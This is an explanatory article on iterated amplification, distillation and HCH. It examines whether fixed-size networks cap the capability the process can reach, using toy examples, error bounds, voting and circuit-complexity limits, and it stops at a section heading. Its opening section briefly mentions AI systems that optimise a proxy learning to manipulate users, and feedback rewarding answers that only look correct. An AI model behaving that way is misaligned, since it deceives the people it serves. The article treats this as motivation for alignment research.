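# Whether bounded distilled models cap the power reachable by iterated amplification

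## What are iterated amplification, distillation and HCH?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that no person can answer or check unaided. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed it in writings from 2016 on, some of them at OpenAI. The method alternates two steps. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI model and combines the answers. In *distillation*, a neural network trains on the results until it can give the same answers directly. The new network is then used as the model in the next round of amplification. The method is based on an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", in which a person can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, without end.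 Because real networks have a fixed size and HCH does not, some people worry that the process levels off below this ideal.

### Questions without a training signal

A machine-learning system improves by comparing its answers with some measure of how good they are. In Go, a program can count the score, and for labelling photographs, people can supply the right labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives examples of tasks where neither a program nor a person can provide such a measure, such as setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network or choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can do these tasks well enough to demonstrate the right answer, or take in enough of the material to grade someone else's. Developers could judge a transit design by its results, but only after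 about ten years. They therefore tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate the users who report it.

The difficulty has become more urgent as models have improved. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how human feedback becomes unreliable once models start to surpass their supervisors, because it can reward answers that only look correct. The paper lists iterated amplification among several proposed remedies.

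The remedy rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sets out. A person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its smaller parts, and can do very small instances of it. For example, someone defending a computer network can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and after enough splitting can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The assumption about splitting is the shakier one, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still describes which tasks split usefully as an open question. However, Christiano and colleagues require only that the splitting help at all. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the next network has something to learn from.

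### One round, and the next

Christiano illustrates amplification with a small example. Suppose a model cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to the model can still find the answer by asking simpler questions. She first asks how solubility is measured, and the model answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre, and how much sugar, and gets 360 grams and 2 kilograms. She divides and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. The model supplied every fact in that answer but could not have produced it alone. The person and the model together form the amplified system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplifyᴴ(X), where H is the human and X is the model.

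The amplified system is slow. It took three calls to the model and some human thought to settle one comparison. So the person works through many questions, and the developers collect pairs of questions and final answers, leaving out the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues also train a second network to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies, and they use it in her place for most questions. The model then trains on the pairs by ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts it so that its answer to each question moves closer to the amplified system's. If the training succeeds, the resulting network, called the distilled model, can answer the salt-and-sugar question and others like it in a single call, meaning one direct answer with no written intermediate steps and no subquestions.

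In the second round, the person has a better helper, the distilled model. Suppose she wants to know which of salt, sugar and baking soda dissolves best. She asks the distilled model to compare salt with sugar, and then the winner with baking soda. This takes two calls, whereas with the original model she would have had to break each comparison into smaller questions again. A second distilled model can then learn to pick the most soluble of three substances in one call, and it becomes the helper in the third round.

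Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, put the scheme in general form. Sort the tasks into levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder than the one before. People supply solutions for T₀, and demonstrations of how to split a task from any level into tasks from the level below. For multiplication, T₀ would hold single-digit products and multiplication by ten, and a demonstration might turn 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. The model solves T₁ by splitting, trains on its own solutions until it can solve T₁ directly, uses that ability to solve T₂ by splitting, and carries on. With Xₜ for the model after round t, the whole method is one line:

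Xₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₜ))

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by a similar loop, with a search through possible moves in the human's place.

Evans and colleagues think it unlikely that distillation will be perfect in general. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. The new network is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified system that trained it. The process improves the network only while amplification adds more than distillation loses.

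### HCH, or amplification without distillation

Iterated amplification without distillation gives HCH, which Christiano defined in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016). He imagined a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect imitation of Hugh, who can consult another, and so on.

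Repeated amplification leads to much the same object. Let A⁺ be the amplification of a model A. If we start from the empty model ∅, which never replies, then ∅⁺ is the human working alone with whatever tools she has, and ∅⁺⁺ is the human with ∅⁺ to help her. Since ∅⁺ is only another human, we can replace each call to it with a call to a human, which turns ∅⁺⁺ into a small organisation of people, with one at the top and one for each subquestion. The same substitution works for ∅⁺⁺⁺ and every later term, so any number of amplifications gives a computation that is simple to write down and calls only the human.

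Christiano argued that under some simple "ergodicity" assumptions, this sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which he described as very similar to HCH. Roughly, the assumptions have to ensure that what happens at the bottom of a very deep tree stops affecting the answer at the top. Amplification leaves Ω unchanged (Ω⁺ = Ω), so a human with Ω as her helper gives the same answers as Ω. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) defines HCH as this fixed point and describes it as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Ω has a short description, but nobody could compute it. If Ω cannot do some task, this way of amplifying will never produce a system that can, whatever networks are used.

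The definition does not always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer fits the definition, because he repeats whatever the machine returns. In the comments under *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano accepted that specifying the human does not determine HCH unless the chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Readers there suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can himself and pass on only questions smaller than the one he received. For the salt-and-sugar question, the chain ends after one step. A mathematical conjecture might be split into lemmas, and those into further lemmas, before each piece reaches someone who can prove it.

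### Weak and strong HCH

HCH has two versions, which differ in what the people in the tree may send each other. In weak HCH, every question and answer is ordinary text short enough for a human to read. In strong HCH, as Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines it, a message may also contain pointers, which are labels that stand for further text of any length. That text may itself contain pointers.

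*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the nonprofit Ought, illustrates the difference with the task of sorting a list of a million elements. Without pointers, the attempt fails at once because the list is too long to give to the first person. With pointers, she receives only a label for the list, which she can open or pass to a helper unread. A book can likewise be passed as a few sentences plus a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH also lets a person send follow-up messages to a helper she has already consulted, whereas weak HCH gives her a fresh copy each time.

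According to Zhu's FAQ, most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, while Christiano means the strong one.

### What the tree costs

The number of people in the tree grows exponentially with its depth. If each person asks ten subquestions, and the splitting goes on for six levels below the original question, the tree needs 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 calls to a human. If each call takes fifteen minutes, as Ought imagines, a single question takes about 278,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person. A seventh level would take about ten times as long. Ought also describes a version with a budget, in which the whole tree gets n calls and each person gives part of their allowance to each helper. HCH is the case where n has no bound. A budget limits the total work by limiting the tree's depth. With ten subquestions per person, a thousand calls run out before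 the third level is complete.

Hard questions may need a much deeper tree than that. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a tree might solve with ten levels in total, ten queries per person and a day of thought for each person. Such a tree would contain more than 1.1 billion people and take about three million years of human thought. Christiano guessed that it would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if it has pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic.

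Distillation avoids this because it does the work for each level only once. After the first network has learned to do what the human does alone, an amplified answer in any later round takes one human answer and ten network calls, however deep the tree that the network stands in for. If, for illustration, 10,000 worked examples per round were enough, seven rounds, which correspond to the tree of 1,111,111 people, would take 70,000 human answers and 600,000 network calls. This is less work than the full tree needs for one question, and each new question afterwards takes a single network call. Using more examples per round raises the totals, but they still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while each new level multiplies the work the tree requires. All of this assumes that the network learns the task it is trained on in each round.

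### What a network of fixed size is

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The question enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output gives the answer, or the next piece of it. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and training changes their values. Training usually doesn't change the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width of the layers, which is how many numbers they pass on for each piece of text. The designers choose these before training.

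Christiano and colleagues used a small network that reads the background material with six layers and answers questions about it with three more, each 512 numbers wide. A larger network, from *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of how networks overfit to repeated data, has 15 layers, a width of 1,664 and 998.3 million parameters, which fill about two gigabytes at two bytes each. That network produces each piece of its answer in one pass through the same 15 layers, however hard the question is, whereas a harder question can get more people in the tree. Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH itself only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

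Christiano and colleagues treat the splitting as an artifact of training and discard it afterwards, so the distilled network does not contain a small copy of the tree. They expect the network to reach answers in its own way, perhaps with heuristics that consider the whole problem. They see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately is often less efficient. For salt and sugar, the network could just store the fact that sugar dissolves better. To answer a question that would occupy a million people, it needs a procedure that fits within its parameters and its fixed number of layers.

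## What exactly is the argument that a fixed-size network sets a ceiling?

Every round of iterated amplification ends with a network of the same size, and a network of that size can produce only a limited set of behaviours. If none of them matches HCH, no number of rounds will produce a network that does. The process also isn't guaranteed to reach the best behaviour that size allows and stay there, because the network also needs room for the intermediate answers that each round builds on.

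### Distillation as the closest match

A policy is a rule that gives an answer to every question. Each setting of a network's parameters produces one policy. The policy class, Π, is the set of all policies that a network of a given size and architecture can produce. The amplified system's policy is usually outside Π, because the system draws on a person and on many calls to the network. Distillation then amounts to finding the policy in Π that is closest to the amplified system's policy.

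"Closest" needs a measure. A simple one is D(π, T), the share of training questions on which a policy π and a target T give different answers. The model after round n+1 is then

Xₙ₊₁ = the member π of Π with the smallest D(π, Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ))

Each new model is the best available approximation to the amplified version of the last one. Real training does worse because data run out and the search for good parameters is imperfect. Ignoring these problems isolates the loss caused by the network's limited size. The measure D also depends on which questions the developers train on, and that choice can determine how capable the models become.

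*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the training of AlphaGo Zero in much the same terms. A search through possible moves yields a far stronger policy than the network alone, and training projects that policy back into the set of functions the network can represent. Much of the added strength is lost in this projection. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the finished program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

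Network size may not explain that whole gap, since longer training might have narrowed it. But the team also trained four differently designed networks on the same fixed set of recorded games. Changing the type of layer raised the rating of the full program, including search, by more than 600 points. The training targets were identical, so the difference came from how much each design could learn from them.

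### A hundred boxes

People often use the word "ceiling" for several distinct claims, and a toy example helps to separate them. A hundred boxes stand in a row. The first is open, and every box contains the code that unlocks the next. Question n asks for the code inside box n. A person can answer question 1 alone, and can answer any later question if someone tells her the code from the box before. She has time to open one box per question. The codes are arbitrary, so the network can't generate them from a rule, and it has room to store only ten. It replies "I don't know" to every other question, and that reply takes up no room.

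HCH answers all hundred questions. The person at the top asks a copy of herself for code 99, who asks another copy for code 98, and so on down to someone who looks in the open box. Three claims about the network are worth keeping apart:

1. No single call to a distilled model can do better than the ceiling.
2. The process may stop below the ceiling.
3. HCH lies above the ceiling.

The ceiling is the best score that any member of Π gets in a single call. Every distilled model is a member of Π, so none can score higher. The argument assumes only that the policy class stays the same from round to round and that people use the network in single calls. Better data, cleverer splitting and more rounds don't raise the ceiling. If the score is the number of codes the network can supply, the ceiling is ten out of a hundred.

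The claim is nearly a tautology, so it is certain but not very informative. It doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, and a network with room for ten thousand codes would have a ceiling far above anything this chain requires. It also doesn't limit the amplified system, which isn't a member of Π. A person helped by a network that holds codes 1 to 10 can answer eleven questions, and AlphaGo Zero plays far better with search than its network does alone.

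### How the process can stop below the ceiling

Suppose the developers train on all hundred questions equally. After the first round the network holds code 1, after the second it holds codes 1 and 2, and after the tenth it is full. In the eleventh round the person asks for code 10, opens box 11 and supplies a new answer. The network can match only ten of her eleven answers. Swapping an old code for the new one would leave its score unchanged, so training doesn't favour the swap, though chance might occasionally produce it. If early questions are even slightly more common than late ones, training works against the swap. The network may well still hold the same ten codes after a thousand rounds.

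Now suppose the developers move the training along the chain. In round 11 they train only on questions 2 to 11, in round 12 on questions 3 to 12, and so on. The network loses code 1, then code 2, and after round 100 it holds codes 91 to 100. The same network and the same person have now reached the hundredth code. They could have done so even if the network had room for only one code, because opening each box takes only the code before it.

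The network never holds more than ten codes in either case. But if the aim is the hundredth code, the best member of Π succeeds, while evenly spread training still fails. The intermediate codes are needed to reach later ones, but they take up capacity that the answers people want in the end also need. Under the measure D, a network gets credit for the answers it matches now, but not for an answer whose only use is to make the next round possible.

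In general, the process stops at any model that is already the closest match to its own amplification, so that X = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(X)). There may be more than one such model, and the first one the process reaches may not be the best in Π. The claim that the process may stop early therefore requires only a stopping point below the ceiling and a training schedule that leads there, with no premise about HCH.

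Real networks divide their capacity in roughly this way. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts each model could reproduce. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters reproduced almost none, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only once the share of biographies passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had more biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

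Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. When a network's capacity is full, total error is lowest if each unit of capacity goes to the data that reduce error most. Facts that appear too rarely therefore get no capacity at all, rather than a small share. They found that leaving out a random part of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, made models memorise significantly more. Training on a short stretch of the chain of boxes works on the same principle. None of these experiments involved amplification, but they show that the training mix determines which answers fit in a network with limited capacity, and that a small change in the mix can have a large effect.

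The boxes are a hard case because arbitrary codes have nothing in common. When one procedure answers every question in the chain, the steps can share the network's capacity. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, taught a network with 14 million parameters to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They then trained it round by round on its own answers to longer sums, and it reached 100 digits. In each round, they took half the training examples from the newest data and half from everything earlier, a compromise between the two schedules for the boxes. This did little harm, presumably because carrying a digit works the same way at any length. Most tasks people would want to use amplification for probably lie between addition and the boxes, with some general method and some facts that no method can derive.

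### Whether HCH lies above the ceiling

The claim that the network cannot match HCH needs more premises than the other two claims. HCH has to give definite answers, so the chain of questions has to end. Splitting the questions has to lead the people in the tree to good answers. Some of those answers have to be beyond every member of Π in a single call. And the score has to count the questions on which HCH and the network differ. In the box example, HCH gets a hundred questions right and the network gets at most ten. But if the score counts only question 100, a network that has stored that one code does as well as HCH.

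Multiplication is a less artificial case. Enough people can multiply numbers of any length by splitting each product into smaller ones. Evans and colleagues point out that a small network of a simple type can't learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even from correct examples. HCH therefore lies above that network's ceiling, though a larger or deeper network would have a higher ceiling.

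The premise that work can be split successfully is disputed for harder intellectual tasks. Christiano himself gave the example of a general relativity textbook written by people who each start without calculus and have only one day. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many people, none of whom has it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AI alignment is very hard, doubted in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) that such a group could accomplish much. He wasn't sure that any number of people of below-average intelligence, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. Christiano replied that experiments could settle the question.

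Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's doubt about HCH's power has less reason to worry about the ceiling. If HCH is weak at a task, a network of modest size may equal or exceed it there, so the criticism that HCH would be feeble at a task counts against the criticism that a network could never match it at that task.

### How the argument developed

Christiano had the policy class in his theory from the beginning. In October 2016 he defined what it means for one policy to be reachable from another. He started with a class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those of a ten-layer neural network, and an ordering in which A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. With A⁺ for the amplification of A, a policy C is reachable from A in either of two cases:

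- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B in the class is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A path to C is therefore a series of policies in the class, each no better than the amplification of the one before it. Christiano's ideal was that every policy in the class should be reachable from the empty policy ∅. He took the size limit as given and didn't require a network that equals HCH.

He called whatever prevents this an obstruction. It divides the class into a lower and an upper part, and amplifying a policy from the lower part never gives anything as good as a policy from the upper part. His example is a person whose brain contains a random function on strings of bits. She takes in one bit per second and then reports the function's value. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no number of rounds can reveal the value for a string longer than N bits. The person's limited time causes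 this obstruction, and a larger network would not remove it.

The hundred boxes contain no obstruction, because every set of ten codes is reachable. The network can move along the chain one code at a time, dropping each old code, until it holds the most distant one it needs. It can then use its remaining room to get the next most distant code in the same way, and so on. Dropping codes is permitted because each policy on a path is allowed to be worse than the amplification of the previous one. Training still stalls after ten boxes, though. A set of codes is reachable if a path to it exists, but a training rule that picks the closest match in each round may never follow that path.

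In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared amplification to the search AlphaGo Zero uses in Go. He wrote that a system like AlphaGo Zero converges towards a fixed point of the operation that improves its policy, which in Go is the search. A fixed-size network can approach that point only as closely as it can represent it. If a network still plays better with search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, it hasn't reached a fixed point of search alone and can only be at a fixed point of search followed by distillation.

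Yudkowsky described the gap in his 2018 critique, writing that training captures "some but not all of the details of winning moves" that a short search reveals. He added that using the trained result in another search gives something stronger than the previous search, but weaker than a search that was actually that broad and deep. Christiano doesn't contest this in his published replies. Yudkowsky didn't dwell on it either, because he was mainly concerned with whether the amplified system would keep the human's values. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, another 2018 critique, raised no real objection to the distillation step. It said that whether the step worked was more an empirical question than a theoretical one, and that the step might add small errors.

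In July 2019, Evans and colleagues stated explicitly that an exponential tree of calls to a model cannot, in general, be distilled into one call, whatever the model. They made this remark about the multiplication example and gave no proof, though some versions of the claim can be proved with complexity theory. In the same paragraph they gave AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, as a reason not to despair. Its network does not contain perfect play, which would take an exponential search, but it plays impressively by human standards, so a network can still be strong even if its ceiling is below the full tree.

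### Errors that multiply

Evans and colleagues also noted that a model learns less easily from its own answers than from correct ones. In the box example, the network either answered correctly or gave no answer. A real network also gives wrong answers, and in the next round it is trained on answers derived from them.

Let e(n) be the share of questions that the model gets wrong after round n. Suppose the person splits each question into k subquestions and never makes a mistake in splitting or combining. Her answer can be wrong only if at least one of the k replies is wrong. The chance of that is at most k·e(n), because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If distillation adds errors on at most a further share d of the questions, then

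e(n+1) ≤ d + k·e(n)

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the same rule for any sequence of steps that succeeds only if every step does. When a task is split into such steps, the result can't be more reliable than the weakest step and is usually less reliable.

With three subquestions, a distillation error of 1%, and a first model that makes only distillation errors, the bound rises from 1% to 4%, 13% and 40%. In the fifth round it passes 100% and stops being informative. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the exact error rate is a little lower (see the second column of figures).

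| Round | Upper bound | Independent errors, no vote | Independent errors, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 1.09% |
| 3 | 13% | 12.2% | 1.11% |
| 4 | 40% | 33.1% | 1.11% |
| 5 | over 100% | 70.4% | 1.11% |

Errors do less damage in a chain than in a tree. With the boxes, k is 1, so errors add up instead of multiplying. Even so, if each round of the moving schedule has a 1% chance of corrupting the newest code, the probability that the hundredth code is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

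The recursion is pessimistic in one respect, since a person may notice that a reply makes no sense. But treating d as a constant is optimistic. By definition, d can't be smaller than the distance between the amplified system and the nearest member of Π. That distance tends to grow as the amplified system moves on to questions that need more capacity or computation, so the error added each round will rise as the network approaches its ceiling. Also, e(n) has to be the error rate on the subquestions people actually ask, which may be harder than the average training question.

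*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) calls this kind of growth "error avalanching" and describes it as a fundamental problem for any model that learns from its own output. Without some check, performance can collapse within a few rounds.

### What voting can and cannot repair

Christiano foresaw the problem in October 2016. He expected reliability to fall with every round of amplification unless a separate step restored it, and he proposed that several copies of the model discuss each question and vote. In the simplest version, the person puts each subquestion to three copies and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.03%. The recursion becomes

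e(n+1) ≤ d + k·(3e(n)² − 2e(n)³)

With the same figures as before, the bound settles near 1.1%, but each question takes nine calls instead of three. Even when errors are independent, the bound climbs again with a vote of three if distillation adds more than about 2.9% error in each round. More votes would raise that limit.

Voting can be extremely effective when each step is easy for the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, into more than a million single moves. For each move they sampled answers from a language model until one answer led every other by a margin of k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is a single rival, the right one wins with probability

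1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p = 99%, a vote with a margin of three goes wrong about once in a million times. If p = 40%, the same vote lowers the chance of getting the right answer from 40% to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

Errors that come from a lack of capacity break this condition because all the copies have the same parameters. If a network that holds ten codes doesn't store code 40, none of its copies do either, so asking three or three hundred of them makes no difference. Random sampling can make the copies word their replies differently or guess differently, but they all draw on the same distribution of answers. Christiano agreed when a reader of his proposal remarked that three identical agents can't usefully be combined. He had assumed that the copies come from a distribution over different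 policies.

How much a vote reduces a 1% error rate therefore depends on whether the copies make the same errors. If the network gets any question wrong once in a hundred tries, a vote removes nearly all the errors. If it always fails on the same 1% of questions, a vote removes none of them, and the bound goes back to 1%, 4%, 13% and 40%. If a tenth of the errors are common to all copies, the error still settles near 1.7% with the vote of three. If more than a third are common to all, no number of votes stops the growth, because each answer depends on three subanswers and the common errors alone increase in every round.

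Measurements on current language models suggest that repeated runs share most of their errors on some tasks. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that, when predicting how individual voters would vote, Anthropic's Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, five runs gave no detectable improvement over one. Different models also tend to fail on the same cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, shows that when errors are positively correlated, even a very large committee keeps an error rate above zero. Aksu adds that shared causes keep the error rate of a majority vote from approaching zero as the committee grows exactly when they can push the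 committee below chance. A missing code does this because every copy fails on the question that needs it.

Networks trained separately are a better source of independent votes. Lee and colleagues trained five networks of the same size from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, a single network was right 31% of the time on average, while the answers that passed the filter were right 93.3% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of questions, because the filter discards questions on which fewer than four networks agree. The networks failed in different ways, and they failed because the products were longer than any they had trained on, not because the networks were too small. After further rounds of training on filtered answers, networks of the same size multiplied nine-digit numbers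 almost perfectly.

When the limit is capacity, training networks separately helps only if they also hold different things. Five networks that can each hold ten codes could hold fifty between them. But a majority vote needs at least three of the five to hold the same code, so it can get at most sixteen right.

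## Is the limit one of storage or of computation in a single call?

A network can fall short of HCH because its parameters can't store the answers, or because it has too few layers to compute them. The hundred boxes were a case of too little storage. For most questions that people would want to break into parts, the number of layers is probably the tighter limit. HCH has a short description, so a network doesn't have to store its answers one by one. But computing an answer from that description can take a very long series of steps, and a single call allows only a fixed number.

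### Room for every function

Suppose that every question is a string of n bits and every answer is yes or no. There are 2ⁿ questions, so a function that answers them all is a table of 2ⁿ bits. With three-bit questions the table has 8 entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill it in. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings, and each setting gives one policy. For the policy class to include every possible table, the network needs

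bP ≥ 2ⁿ

A network that falls slightly short of this cannot produce most tables. If it is ten bits short, it can produce at most one table in 1,024.

Accepting some wrong answers doesn't help much. To be able to match any table on all but a fraction ε of the questions, the network still needs about (1 − H(ε))·2ⁿ bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 1% errors, that is 92% of the full table. With 11% errors, it is half, which lets a network of the same size handle questions only one bit longer.

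### How much a parameter holds

A billion 16-bit parameters take up 16 billion bits, but trained networks store far less information than that. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew how many bits of information the facts contained. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter once each fact had come up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after 100 times. The shape of the network made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

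Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how many bits could be saved in encoding those strings by using the trained network, and found a saving of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

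An experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) comes closest to the yes/no table, because the networks had to learn random labels. They stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. The networks were tiny (the smallest held about 4,900 bits), so applying this figure to a billion parameters is a long extrapolation.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Bits in a billion parameters | Largest n with room for any table |
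|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 billion | 29 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 billion | 30 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 billion | 31 |
| Every bit of a 16-bit parameter | 16 | 16 billion | 33 |

The last row is a hard upper bound, and the others show what training achieved. Which row is used hardly matters, because doubling the storage adds only one bit to n, and a trillion parameters would add ten.

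Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, so for questions as long as a sentence, almost every function lies outside the policy class of any network anyone could build. If HCH were a typical function, no such network could represent it.

### Why HCH is not a typical function

HCH has a lot of structure. Specifying it requires describing a person, her tools, the rule by which she consults copies of herself, and the depth of the tree. Suppose a network with a billion 16-bit parameters could imitate one person for fifteen minutes. Then 16 billion bits, plus a few for the rule, would determine the whole tree's answers. Recording a depth of a million levels would take only about twenty more bits. The same description covers all hundred-character questions, for which a table of answers would have 2⁸⁰⁰ entries.

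The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Morris and colleagues base their definition of memorisation on this measure. Their example is the question of what 2¹⁰⁰ is. The answer has 31 digits, but a network that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to memorise them. HCH's answers are compressible in the same way. The counting argument shows that most tables don't fit into a network, but it doesn't show this for a table that a short program can generate.

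Each extra level adds almost nothing to the description of the tree but multiplies the computation needed to run it. A network could store a perfect description of the person and the rule and still be unable to compute the tree's answer, because a single call doesn't allow enough computation to go through the tree.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, draws a similar division. He measures distillation by the share of inputs on which the new model disagrees with the old one, as D does. He argues that we should not expect to distil an arbitrary neural network into a simpler model, so success must depend on some structure in the original. But he also proves that if the simpler class can match every original arbitrarily closely, very few examples are enough. The number grows only as log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of errors and δ is the chance of exceeding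 it, however large the two classes are. The theorem allows unlimited computing time, and it assumes that a close match exists, which is the point in dispute for HCH.

### What has to be stored

Facts are different, because no rule generates them. If the people in the tree can use a library, its contents are part of HCH's description, and a network without access to the library has to store the parts the answers depend on. The codes in the hundred boxes are facts of this kind.

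How tight the limit is depends on which facts people need. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the Wikidata database with 100 passes through the data. A network of moderate size therefore seems able to hold textbook knowledge but not exhaustive records.

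These figures also assume that useful facts make up most of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk text with one part useful text, with each useful fact appearing 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two. A similar marker might also keep stepping-stone answers from crowding out others in iterated amplification.

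### A fixed number of steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Evans and colleagues mention that the networks Christiano and colleagues trained were too. A transformer splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a step called attention adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens to each token's list. A small feedforward network then transforms each list separately.

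Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but it cannot start until the previous layer has finished. A longer question therefore requires more arithmetic in total but the same number of sequential steps.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used circuits to derive an exact limit from this. A circuit is a set of simple gates that pass bits to one another without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0 on 110011, which has four. The class TC⁰ contains the yes/no problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with input length and whose depth stays constant.

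Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single call to a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof makes two assumptions, in which n is the number of input tokens:

- Every number inside the network has at most O(log n) bits, that is, at most some constant times log n.
- The feedforward networks can run in an amount of memory proportional to their own input, which is also O(log n) bits.

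The theorem uses the "uniform" version of TC⁰, in which one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length n. Without such a condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and a family of them could solve problems that no algorithm can.

The proof translates each layer into a threshold circuit of constant depth. A feedforward network that reads c·log₂ n bits has only 2^(c·log₂ n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can look up its output in a table. Attention requires adding n numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. With a fixed number of layers, the total depth is also constant.

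The assumption about precision is mild. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, read up to 2,048 tokens, and eleven bits are enough to number them. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per number, which is enough to identify any position in the question but much too little to encode a long question in a single number. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any algorithm relied on numbers of unlimited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit holds even at precision far beyond anything practical.

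The theorem does not cover a network that reads its own earlier output, so a model can exceed the limit by writing out reasoning steps. Within a single call, the limit may be hard to avoid. Transformers have few sequential steps because their designers wanted to process all the tokens at once, which makes training on huge datasets feasible. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any architecture equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

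### Five objects and a long list of shuffles

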